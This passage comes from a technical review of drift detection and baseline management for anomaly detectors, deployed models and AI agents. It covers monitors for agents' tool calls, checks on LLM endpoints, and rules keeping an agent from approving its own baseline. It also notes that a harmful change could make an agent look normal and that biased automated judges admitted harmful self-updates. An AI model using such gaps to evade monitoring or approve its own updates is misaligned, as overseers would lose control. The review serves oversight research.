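where L is the usual training error, θ_i and θ*_i are the old and new values of parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The weight Ω_i is large if the parameter matters for old cases that OWAD kept in step 3. Parameters that matter only for discarded cases can change freely. A half-life makes all old records fade at the same rate, whereas OWAD tries to forget only those that no longer fit. It could still discard a yearly report if nothing similar occurred in the new sample.

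On both network traffic and system logs, the test detected a known shift with calibrated scores but missed it with raw scores.

In a test on 214 days of supercomputer logs, Han and colleagues used their method, OWAD, to update a monitor once, with labels for at most 30% of the new data. Two periods later, the monitor raised 2,519 false alarms and missed 35 anomalies, compared with 6,585 and 39 without the update. Its F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of anomalies detected (recall), was 0.65 with the update and 0.42 without it. Ordinary retraining with the same number of labels reached only 0.43, but some simpler methods did better than OWAD when people labelled nearly all the data.

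Early updates helped most. When OWAD's first update came one period later, the monitor's F-score in the same final test was below 0.45. Han and colleagues suggest that a shift becomes harder to correct as it grows.

They also ran a field trial with a power-grid company in China, using logs from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks. They report false alarms for three devices they consider representative.

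| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update cut false alarms by 91% on device B and 97% on device C. On device B, the number of users and the use of file transfers had changed gradually. On device C, a system update in about week 9 had changed the order in which services started. For labelling, an operator needed about half an hour to check and explain some 200 logs from device A.

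The trial doesn't show whether the updated monitors could still detect attacks, because the researchers had no record of real ones. A monitor that accepted almost everything would also have raised few false alarms. The shift test wasn't very sensitive, since it found no shift on device A even though false alarms there rose more than fivefold.

### Successors without human labels

Later systems try to do without the labelling. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng et al., 2025) describes the difficulty as a paradox. A system that could reliably tell which new data are malicious would already have solved detection, and one that can't may train on data from an attack.

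METANOIA tries to avoid this by also tracking where data came from. It monitors a computer's processes, files and network connections, and initially treats every outside connection as suspicious. Suspicion passes to any process that receives data from one and to any file that the process writes, but weakens at each step. When a process behaves unusually but carries little suspicion, METANOIA adds it to a pool of harmless novelties that the model revisits in later updates. It keeps suspicious processes out of the pool.

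On six sets of recorded activity with simulated attacks, METANOIA averaged a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.95 for 15-minute windows. KAIROS, an earlier system that doesn't keep learning, scored 0.33 and 0.66. Most of the improvement came from detecting more attacks, since false alarms fell only from 7.3 to 6.7 per dataset on average.

Ying and colleagues relabelled the data, and KAIROS did worse in their test than in its original paper. The recordings cover six to ten days each, so they provide little evidence about drift over months. The protection is also incomplete, because METANOIA trains on all the data in a window whenever the window contains harmless new behaviour, and that data could include part of an attack.

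An operator could track the origin of data for an agent too. A new pattern of writes would be more suspicious if the agent had just read an unfamiliar web page than if it had read only the company's own files. But this would not help if an employee gave the agent a harmful instruction.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) presents NetSight, a system that updates its model using the model's own labels instead of human ones. The model first learns from labelled normal traffic and attacks. NetSight then labels new traffic by its similarity to average normal traffic, and selects cases for an update much as OWAD does. To protect old knowledge, it keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains the new one to preserve the similarities between cases that the copy learned.

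On network traffic from 2011, NetSight had an F-score of 0.963 after its update, compared with 0.893 for OWAD, which had human labels for 5% of the new data. By 2014, the traffic had changed so much that no method did better than guessing. Before then, retraining on all the old and new data worked better than NetSight's selective update but took more computing.

A second test, which moved from 2017 traffic to 2019 traffic, is weak evidence because Mousavipour and colleagues had to generate 98% of the normal 2019 cases artificially. NetSight also classifies new behaviour by old standards, so if legitimate work comes to resemble a past attack, it may label that work as an attack and then learn from the wrong label.

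### A frozen and a rolling baseline together

An operator can keep both a frozen baseline, which measures the total change since approval, and a rolling one, which measures sudden change. In the table, the four-tool agent moves from its original mix to its later one, with more writes and no exports. The rolling baseline covers the previous ten days, and the figures are total variation distances without noise.

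| What the agent does | Distance from frozen baseline | Distance from rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through a steady 150-day shift | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| At the end of that shift | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| First day after an overnight switch | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Eleventh day after the switch | 0.15 | 0 |
| Returns to its original mix for a day, months later | 0 | 0.15 |

Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.02 on an ordinary day, so the rolling baseline gives no usable sign of the steady shift. The frozen baseline shows the shift clearly but misses the return to the original mix. That return might mean that someone has reinstalled old software or is using the retired export tool.

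Once a legitimate change has raised the distance from the frozen baseline to 0.15, the distance stays there. A further change of 0.10 could move it anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, depending on the direction of the change, so a harmful change could make the agent look more normal. The operator can measure each tool separately, or add a newer frozen baseline after reviewing the first change.

Earlier work has also compared a long memory with a short one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners*, trained one model on a long stretch of data and another on recent data, and used the gap in their performance to decide when to update or reset each. *LUNAR* (2020) declares drift when a model trained on recent data predicts better than a stable one. Both methods need labels, so an operator can't apply them directly to a log of tool calls.

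For agents that keep learning, *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) recommends tracking drift from both the previous version and a stable reference, as well as performance on old tests. Direct evidence for using the two references together is scarce. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* describes both a fixed and a moving reference but uses each on a different dataset. Fernandez ran both on the same simulated agents, but the two scores measured different things. Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of baseline on the same recordings but tested them only one at a time.

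Their results suggest that if either baseline can raise an alarm, the operator will get the false alarms of both. On SWaT, the frozen baseline would have flagged most normal moments. It may work better to have someone review the trend against the frozen baseline every month and to use only the rolling baseline for immediate alarms.

### When to set a new baseline

A known release is the easiest trigger to automate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that each approved agent have a profile with an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that invalidate it. The list includes a new model or surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour, more consequential kinds of action, new access, a new owner and the removal of a critical control. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that when a provider forces customers onto a new model, the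 operator treat the move as a release and retest the agent, even if none of its own code has changed.

Releases don't account for every shift. In the power-grid trial, a release trigger would have caught the change on device C but probably not the gradual change on device B. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent and found that its performance also changed at times with no recorded release.

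A schedule can catch gradual changes only if it suits their speed. *ERRAND* (2026) provides some related evidence on how often agents should recheck facts about tools stored in their memories. A policy with fixed half-lives scored 68.3% when the tools changed slowly and 46.7% when they changed ten times as fast. A policy that adjusted its checks to the observed changes scored 69.7% and 67.5%, respectively. At the fastest rate, the fixed schedule did worse than rechecking everything eagerly.

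Alarms can start a review at any time, and Han and colleagues recommend checking for shifts both periodically and after suspicious events. The reviewer then has to establish whether the baseline or the behaviour is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises diagnosing the cause of a test failure before changing any threshold. That rule is useful here because an operator who is tired of alarms could otherwise approve whatever caused them.

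Sometimes the old baseline can no longer support a comparison. Oda's drift detector returns a separate result when old and new data barely overlap, prompting the operator to collect more data or reset the reference. This would apply if an agent replaced ten specialised tools with a web browser. None of the changes in Oda's main tests was large enough to produce this result, so its usefulness is uncertain.

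### Who approves it

Neither the agent nor any program that tries to improve it should approve the agent's baseline. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires the component that proposes a change to be separate from the one that runs in production. The proposal goes through the normal release process with test cases, the failures that prompted it and a way to undo the change.

Riskier changes can require more approval. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) places changes of wording in a low-risk tier, changes to memory or task routing in a middle one, and new access to sensitive data or outside actions in a high one. The operator assigns the tier before seeing any test results, so that good results can't justify a lighter review.

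A series of small approvals can add up to a large change. Lonkar therefore requires a "bridge test" between each new reference and the one before it. If replacement k may lower performance by at most ρ_k, and the current agent may be at most ε below the latest reference, its total loss since the first reference is at most

ε + Σ ρ_k, summed over all replacements.

If each of five baseline replacements allows a loss of 2 percentage points and ε is 3 points, the agent could be 13 points worse than the original without failing any test. The operator should therefore also limit the total loss relative to the original. The same applies to the four-tool agent's mix of calls, where three approved steps of 0.05 could add up to the whole distance of 0.15.

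The bound holds, with a stated probability, only if every test uses the same measure and the same kind of tasks. It also requires many scored cases. In one of Lonkar's examples, the first test needs about 85,000 for each measure, and later tests need more.

Automated approval depends on the quality of the judge. In Lonkar's simulations, a judge that overrated proposed changes by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. Correcting its scores against a trusted evaluation prevented all of these errors. But when the sample used for the correction showed a bias of only 0.05, harmful changes got through in every run. Lonkar did not test the method on a real agent.

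The old baseline remains useful after a new one is approved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises operators to keep the old version runnable and repeat some of its tests alongside the new one. If the old version now fails tests it used to pass, something in the test environment has changed, and the comparison isn't valid until the operator knows what.

Approval can also remove legacy behaviour from the four-tool agent's baseline at once. The retired export tool would otherwise take months to fade from a baseline with a 30-day half-life. A reviewer who finds the request that retired it can set its expected share to zero the same day, so the next export call raises an alarm.

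## Do drift alarms help in real deployments?

Reviewing alarms and approving new baselines takes people's time. This is worthwhile only if models get worse when left alone, alarms go off when that happens, and acting on an alarm works better than updating on a fixed schedule. Artificial data streams can't show whether these conditions hold in practice, because researchers decide in advance how much harm the drift will do. Records from hospitals, app stores and data centres provide better evidence.

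### How much models lose when left alone

The widely quoted figure that 91% of models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and repeated this thousands of times with different dates.

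Of the 128 combinations, 91% showed some form of degradation, which could be a larger error or just a more variable one. The figure doesn't show how badly the models degraded or how many deployed models degrade. Many of the combinations were also similar, since 15 of the datasets covered US airports and 11 covered individual stocks. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for examining tissue samples, warns against reading the figure as the proportion of such tools that will degrade.

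Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, so the result shows that models can degrade even without an obvious change. The type of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

Malware detection has some of the largest measured performance losses. Published detectors of malicious Android apps had F-scores of up to 0.99, but researchers usually tested them on a random split of the data, so a detector could train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and the training data often included programs from the same families as the test cases.

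*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two of these detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malicious. With a random split, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they were trained on 2014 apps and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

A high share of malware in the test data can hide such losses. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. But a detector that labelled every app malicious would have scored 0.95 on that test.

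Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found the same problem in more recent data covering a longer period. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years up to 2025. One detector, which used permissions and other features of an app's files, had an F-score of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 onwards. Its AUC fell much less over the same periods, from 0.98 to 0.82 and then 0.84. The detector could still rank malicious apps above harmless ones fairly well, so an outdated alarm threshold probably caused part of the drop in F-score.

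Although attackers change their software to avoid detection, Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 patterns than malicious ones had. They found the largest difference in how an app's functions call one another, and suggest that new programming interfaces and development practices caused the change, which would make it a normality shift.

Training on newer data doesn't necessarily keep a detector accurate for long. *DRIFT* (2026) tested models that detect the web addresses malware generates to contact its controllers. Those trained on 2023 data began with fairly low error rates but deteriorated rapidly within one or two years.

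*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports smaller losses in four AI systems tracked for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation deployed them. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their alert thresholds in that time. The table compares their performance before deployment and after the first six months of use.

| What the system predicts | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
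|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope compares the predicted differences in risk between patients with the actual differences. It is 1 if they match and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme. During the first six months, the AUCs of the deterioration and sepsis systems each fell by only 0.01, but their slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. An operator who tracked only AUC would have noticed the problem late. Staff use predicted risks to decide which patients need urgent attention, so they could have been responding to the wrong number of patients in the meantime.

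### Whether alarms go off when performance falls

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of drift alarms because the change it caused was large and had a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A model checked each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One drift detector compared the images in compressed form, another compared the model's outputs, and a third combined the two. All three used maximum mean discrepancy to compare samples.

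The combined detector raised an alarm, with some delay, when COVID-19 patients arrived and again when the first wave ended. The model's average AUC barely changed. Kore and colleagues report pandemic results only for the combined detector, so it's unclear whether either of the other two would have raised an alarm.

The steady AUC shows only that the model still did its old task about as well as before. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC can't establish that the model was safe to use during the pandemic. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. In a separate test, the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital. Average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings changed more.

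Sample size had a large effect on detection. In another test, the researchers replaced part of a typical sample with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images, the combined detector picked up the change with 40% of the sample replaced. With 500 images, it never did, even at 50%. In the pandemic test, 500 images had been enough, probably because that change was much larger. A clinic that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

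Detection also depended on which patients became more common. With 4,000 images, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Operators therefore can't assume that a detector is equally sensitive to changes in every patient group.

A drift alarm can be useful even when measured performance is steady, because the measurement may be out of date. Suppose a hospital checks a model each month on 90 men and 10 women, the same mix as its patients. If the model is wrong for 5% of men and 25% of women, the measured error rate is 7%. If 90% of patients are later women, the true error rate rises to 23%, but the monthly check still gives 7% unless someone changes the sample. A drift alarm could prompt them to do so.

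In other cases, the data changed substantially but performance did not clearly suffer. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a public dataset of 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between the first and second halves of the dataset, 190 of the 428 recorded features shifted at the 0.1% significance level, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one such shift on average. Yet the model's performance either did not fall or fell in only some of the comparisons.

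Monitoring the model's error rate did not solve the problem, because fraud is so rare that the rate fluctuated widely. In 51 of 54 test configurations, ADWIN used all its allowed retrainings on false alarms before the drift being tested began.

Even a change in how inputs relate to outcomes may do limited harm. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compared intensive-care records from different years between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 links between patient characteristics and death had changed. A model fitted to earlier patients still ranked later ones well, because the changes partly cancelled each other out. Its main error was predicting too many deaths, which a correction to the baseline risk could fix without retraining the model.

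*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes one way an alarm can be correct but irrelevant. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers and uses only some combinations of them to reach its answer. The researchers changed these numbers in two chest X-ray models without changing the answers. A detector monitoring the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one monitoring the outputs raised none.

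The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or adding noise. The internal detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. The average shift in the predicted probabilities gave the best estimate of how much less accurate those probabilities had become, but a measure based on the internal numbers ranked best for losses in AUC. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a signal. The changes were artificial, and both models had performed below the researchers' own quality standard from the start, so the results explain how alarms can fail to match harm but don't show how often this happens.

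Kopanitsa found that a simpler signal, the share of expected inputs missing at prediction time, tracked harm in all four hospital systems. As this share rose, calibration got worse, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42, where zero means no link. The coefficients for changes in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was clearly different from zero. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

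Missing inputs can be counted immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks. But Kopanitsa measured associations and did not set an alarm threshold, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Two quantities that drift steadily for two years can also appear linked by coincidence. The main analysis allowed for a time trend, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Even so, missing inputs are easy to count and give staff something to investigate. For an AI agent, a similar measure would be the share of tool calls that return an error or nothing.

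### Retraining on an alarm or on a schedule

Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, compared the two approaches on IT operations data, using 67 series of hourly traffic from Yahoo and 17 series of server measurements from Amazon. The main test used a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly.

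The researchers retrained the network either on a schedule, every week for Yahoo and every day for Amazon, or only after an alarm, when a drift detector called FEDD found that the shape of the series had changed. They tried each approach with all the data so far and with a sliding window of recent data. The table shows the F-scores.

| Training data | When it retrained | Yahoo | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
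| Original data only | Never | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| All data so far | On schedule | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| All data so far | After an alarm | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Recent data only | On schedule | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Recent data only | After an alarm | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Retraining on a schedule and retraining after a drift alarm both worked better than never retraining, and the schedule did at least as well as the alarms in every case. With recent data, the two approaches had similar precision, but the network retrained on a schedule found more of the anomalies. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that FEDD, the drift detector, missed some of the drift. Scheduled retraining also took place after every period, so part of its advantage may come from more frequent updates. They did not measure how much computation each approach used, and the longest series covered only two months.

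Dropping old data helped this network but not every model. Spectral Residual, which breaks a series down into its frequencies, scored 0.25 on the Yahoo data without updates and 0.19 when it used only recent data. A shorter record may not contain enough information about those frequencies. Operators should therefore test both options on their own monitor.

To reflect limited resources for retraining, Dasari allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. The old model stayed in use while its replacement was being trained and deployed. The real data were network traffic and loan records, with artificial drift added halfway through. The table shows average accuracy after the drift for models that did not learn between retrainings.

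| When the model retrained | Network traffic | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 84% | 70% |
| When the error rate passed a threshold | 76% | 67% |
| When ADWIN raised an alarm | 71% | 69% |
| Never | 29% | 49% |

The error threshold often reacted to noise before the drift. In tests on artificial data with short deployment times, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. ADWIN often missed gradual drift, leaving most of its retrainings unused. Alarms did slightly better than the schedule only when the artificial data kept switching between two patterns, and that difference could have been due to chance.

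The test design somewhat favoured retraining on a schedule. Because the drift came halfway through, a schedule always had about half of its retrainings left. When the limit on retrainings was strict, early false alarms used them all up before the real drift, whereas many companies could pay for another. The test also used only three versions of each real dataset, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

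When models also learned from every new label, the one that never retrained did about as well as the others. But this test used simple linear models that received each label immediately, so an operator who has to wait weeks for labels might not get the same result.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put errors and retraining on one scale. With R retrainings and an error rate of e_t in period t, the total cost is

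C = α × R + Σ e_t, summed over all periods t,

where α is the cost of one retraining compared with the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose retraining would lower the error rate by 10 percentage points. If α is 0.1, it pays for itself after one period, but if α is 0.9, it takes nine.

On the Australian electricity records, the best possible retraining schedule, chosen with full knowledge of the future, included 5.6 retrainings on average when α was 0.1 and none when it was 0.9. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases, because drift detectors don't factor in the cost of retraining.

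These tests were less favourable to schedules than Dasari's. Regol and colleagues compared drift detectors with a schedule whose frequency had been tuned on earlier data, measuring total cost over a range of values for α. ADWIN had a lower cost than the schedule on four of the five real datasets, mostly by small margins. Two other detectors, KSWIN and FHDDM, had a higher cost than the schedule on all five. Whether alarms are better than a schedule therefore depends partly on the detector.

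Forecasting did better than either. The method by Regol and colleagues predicts the future error rates of the current model and a retrained one, then retrains only if the expected saving justifies the cost. It had the lowest cost on four of the five real datasets and was a close second on the fifth. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) also reports that a learned policy did better than a fixed schedule when labels arrived late. The two retrained about equally often, so the gain came from better timing rather than extra updates.

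The choice of cases to label can matter as much as the timing. Pendlebury and colleagues updated DREBIN every month with the apps it classified with the least confidence. Labelling 1% of new apps, or 709 in two years, raised its score from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. Kamol and colleagues tested two methods that each chose 400 apps a month for labelling. On apps from 2018 onwards, one scored 0.71 and the other 0.21.

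For an operator who can retrain cheaply and gets labels regularly, retraining on a schedule is a reasonable default. An alarm is useful for prompting someone to look for a cause that retraining might not fix. If laboratory results are arriving late, for example, the hospital needs to repair the data feed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats alerting staff and returning to an earlier model as alternatives to retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining only after people have investigated the cause.

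### What replayed records leave out

Most of these studies replay old data through a model as if it were arriving live, and that data rarely shows when a drift actually happened. The X-ray data has a known drift date because of the pandemic, but the Yahoo and Amazon series have none, so nobody can tell whether FEDD missed a harmful drift or correctly ignored a harmless one.

Researchers can insert a drift at a known point, as Dasari did, but they then have to choose suitable data. He rejected three of five real datasets because the drift did no consistent harm in the fraud data, the wind-farm records had too few usable time periods, and the task in the pump records was too easy for drift to matter. This selection makes sense for comparing retraining policies, but it leaves only datasets in which drift clearly does harm. The results may therefore overstate how much a typical operator would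 gain from any kind of retraining.

Labels in old records can also be better than those an operator would have had at the time. Both Android studies labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three programs, which made up about 13% of the collection that Pendlebury and colleagues drew on and were probably among the hardest to classify. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. The replayed detectors received these settled verdicts every month, whereas a real company would have had to rely on early verdicts or its own analysts.

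The largest gap in replays is how people respond to alarms, since nobody investigates an alarm, repairs a data feed or begins to ignore a monitor that is often wrong. The hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied were in real use, but that makes their accuracy harder to measure. One system predicted which patients would need intensive care within 24 hours. If staff acted on a warning and the patient recovered without intensive care, the record would show a wrong prediction. Some of the measured decline could therefore reflect successful treatment.

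The power-grid trial of OWAD involved staff, but it had no record of real attacks. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would assign some sites to retrain after alarms and others to retrain on a schedule, then compare the harm and staff hours at each.

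## Which drift monitors have been tested on language models and agents?

Records from a hospital model or a malware detector are broadly comparable from month to month because the job stays the same, but an AI agent's job changes with each assignment. Opening a payroll file may be necessary for one task and breach the agent's limits on the next, yet the log entry looks the same. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a security team may need to know what the assignment was, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted the task.

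An agent's baseline therefore has to describe the mix of actions within each kind of task, P(a|k) in the earlier notation, rather than the overall mix P(a). This takes more data. If the four-tool agent's 1,000 daily calls are split equally among 20 kinds of task, the sampling error in the daily mix rises from about 0.02 overall to about 0.08 within each kind.

Some agents exist too briefly to have their own baseline. Help Net Security reports a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see such an agent's network traffic without being able to tell which agent sent it. Any baseline would have to cover all agents that do the same kind of work.

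Language models are also hard to monitor because their output is usually partly random, and because their calculations vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities it gave to possible next words kept fluctuating. A monitor therefore has to compare distributions of answers, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

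The model can also change without the operator's knowledge. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Answers to fixed questions

One way to remove the effect of the task is to ask the same questions every time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from a reference model and from an endpoint, the address through which software reaches a model. They then apply maximum mean discrepancy, the test that compares similarities within and between two samples. Their kernel is

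k(y, y′) = the number of positions at which answers y and y′ have the same token,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Two ten-token answers that differ in three places have a similarity of 7. The test compares only answers to the same question.

In simulations, the prompts were the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages, and the model continued each for up to 50 tokens. The altered models had either compressed weights or a hidden statistical watermark in their output. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected changes much less often when the weights had lost only a little numerical precision. It could also detect extra training on computer code using only the Wikipedia prompts, so the prompts don't have to match the subject of the change.

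Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The answers from 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results. Each test cost less than $1. These differences aren't necessarily drift, because an endpoint may have differed from the published weights since its launch. To detect drift, an operator would need to compare an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones.

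*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. It found that one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official models' answers on two sets of exam questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is running the right model, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

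Regular checks need a cheaper test. Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages these values for each token over repeated requests. The statistic is

S = average of |ā_i − b̄_i| over all observed tokens i,

where ā_i and b̄_i are token i's average log probabilities in the two periods. A permutation test converts S into a p-value.

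One study compared three drift monitors on 290 altered versions of five models. The alterations included extra training, random noise and the removal of some weights.

| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is clear, but the advantage in AUC over the algebra questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Model Equality Testing scored lower here than its earlier results might suggest, partly because many of the changes were very small.

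Hourly checks of 189 live endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

The live monitor compared each day's answers with the previous day's. It raised an alarm only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This method suits sudden updates but can miss a slow change, as other rolling baselines can.

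*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting model changes that needs only the model's output, not log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. B3IT uses the lowest randomness setting, at which a model nearly always gives its most probable token. A small change in the model usually leaves that token the same, but if two tokens are tied for most probable, even a tiny change can break the tie.

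B3IT finds such questions by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five prompts. At each later check, it takes three new answers per prompt, measures their total variation distance from that prompt's reference answers, and averages the distances across prompts. If the reference answers to a prompt split equally between two tokens, three new answers have an average distance of 0.25 when nothing has changed, but 0.5 when the model now always gives one of the two.

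In tests on altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing cost $67 a year and reached 0.88, even with its settings tuned for the comparison. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the alteration was a single step of extra training.

The researchers used B3IT to check 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days, comparing each result with the original reference. They found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public change log entry showing that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no known explanation.

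The best prompts for B3IT differ between models, so an operator has to search for new ones after the model is replaced. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same questions for every endpoint, before and after a change.

All these tests can help an operator work out when a provider updated a model without announcing it, but they can't show whether the update matters for an agent's work. A test that detects one step of extra training will flag many harmless changes. Questions sent directly to the model also won't reveal changes to the agent's memory, tools or assignments.

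### Groups of agents

A monitor can also put questions to the whole agent, including its stored information. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) built 99 agents that each imitated a member of the US Congress. All used the same language model, but each had a database of its politician's Twitter posts. For each question, the agent received the two most relevant posts from before a given date.

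The method works in four steps:

1. It asks every agent the same 100 questions 25 times at each date.
2. A separate model converts each answer into 768 numbers, which the method averages over the 25 repeats.
3. It calculates the distance between every pair of agents, including the same agent at different dates, and places them all on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible.
4. It measures how far an agent has moved between two dates, then shuffles that agent's answers between the dates to see how large a movement chance would produce.

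Bridgeford and Helm used 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, about six months apart. They treated COVID-19 as a natural experiment because it should have changed politicians' views on public health more than their views on unrelated subjects. They ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how far the agents moved, then tested whether the largest movements fell closest to the middle of the first two pandemic years.

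| Questions | Correlation with closeness to the pandemic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The questions about sweets are a useful control. A general change in how politicians wrote posts would have affected those answers too, but there is no reason it would have peaked with the pandemic. The contrast with general politics is less convincing because, with only 13 intervals, the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

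In simulations, the test for single agents gave false alarms 5% to 10% of the time, against a target of 5%. A separate test for groups of agents stayed close to the target and needed much less computing. It randomly swaps each agent's two dates instead of shuffling its individual answers.

The posts changed naturally, but the researchers built the agents afterwards and kept the language model fixed. The agents answered each question without remembering earlier ones. Bridgeford and Helm point out that some change is expected in an agent with memory. A monitor for such an agent would first have to estimate the agent's normal rate of change, then detect faster or otherwise unusual change. They leave such a monitor for future work.

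### Sequences of actions

Fixed questions show how an agent answers, but an operator also needs to know what it does during real tasks. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read during a task, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent reaches the elevated level when it reads credentials, and the violated level if it then sends data out irreversibly.

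The monitor uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. If P is the matrix of these chances, then

chance of a violation within h steps = the entry of Pʰ from the current level to "violated".

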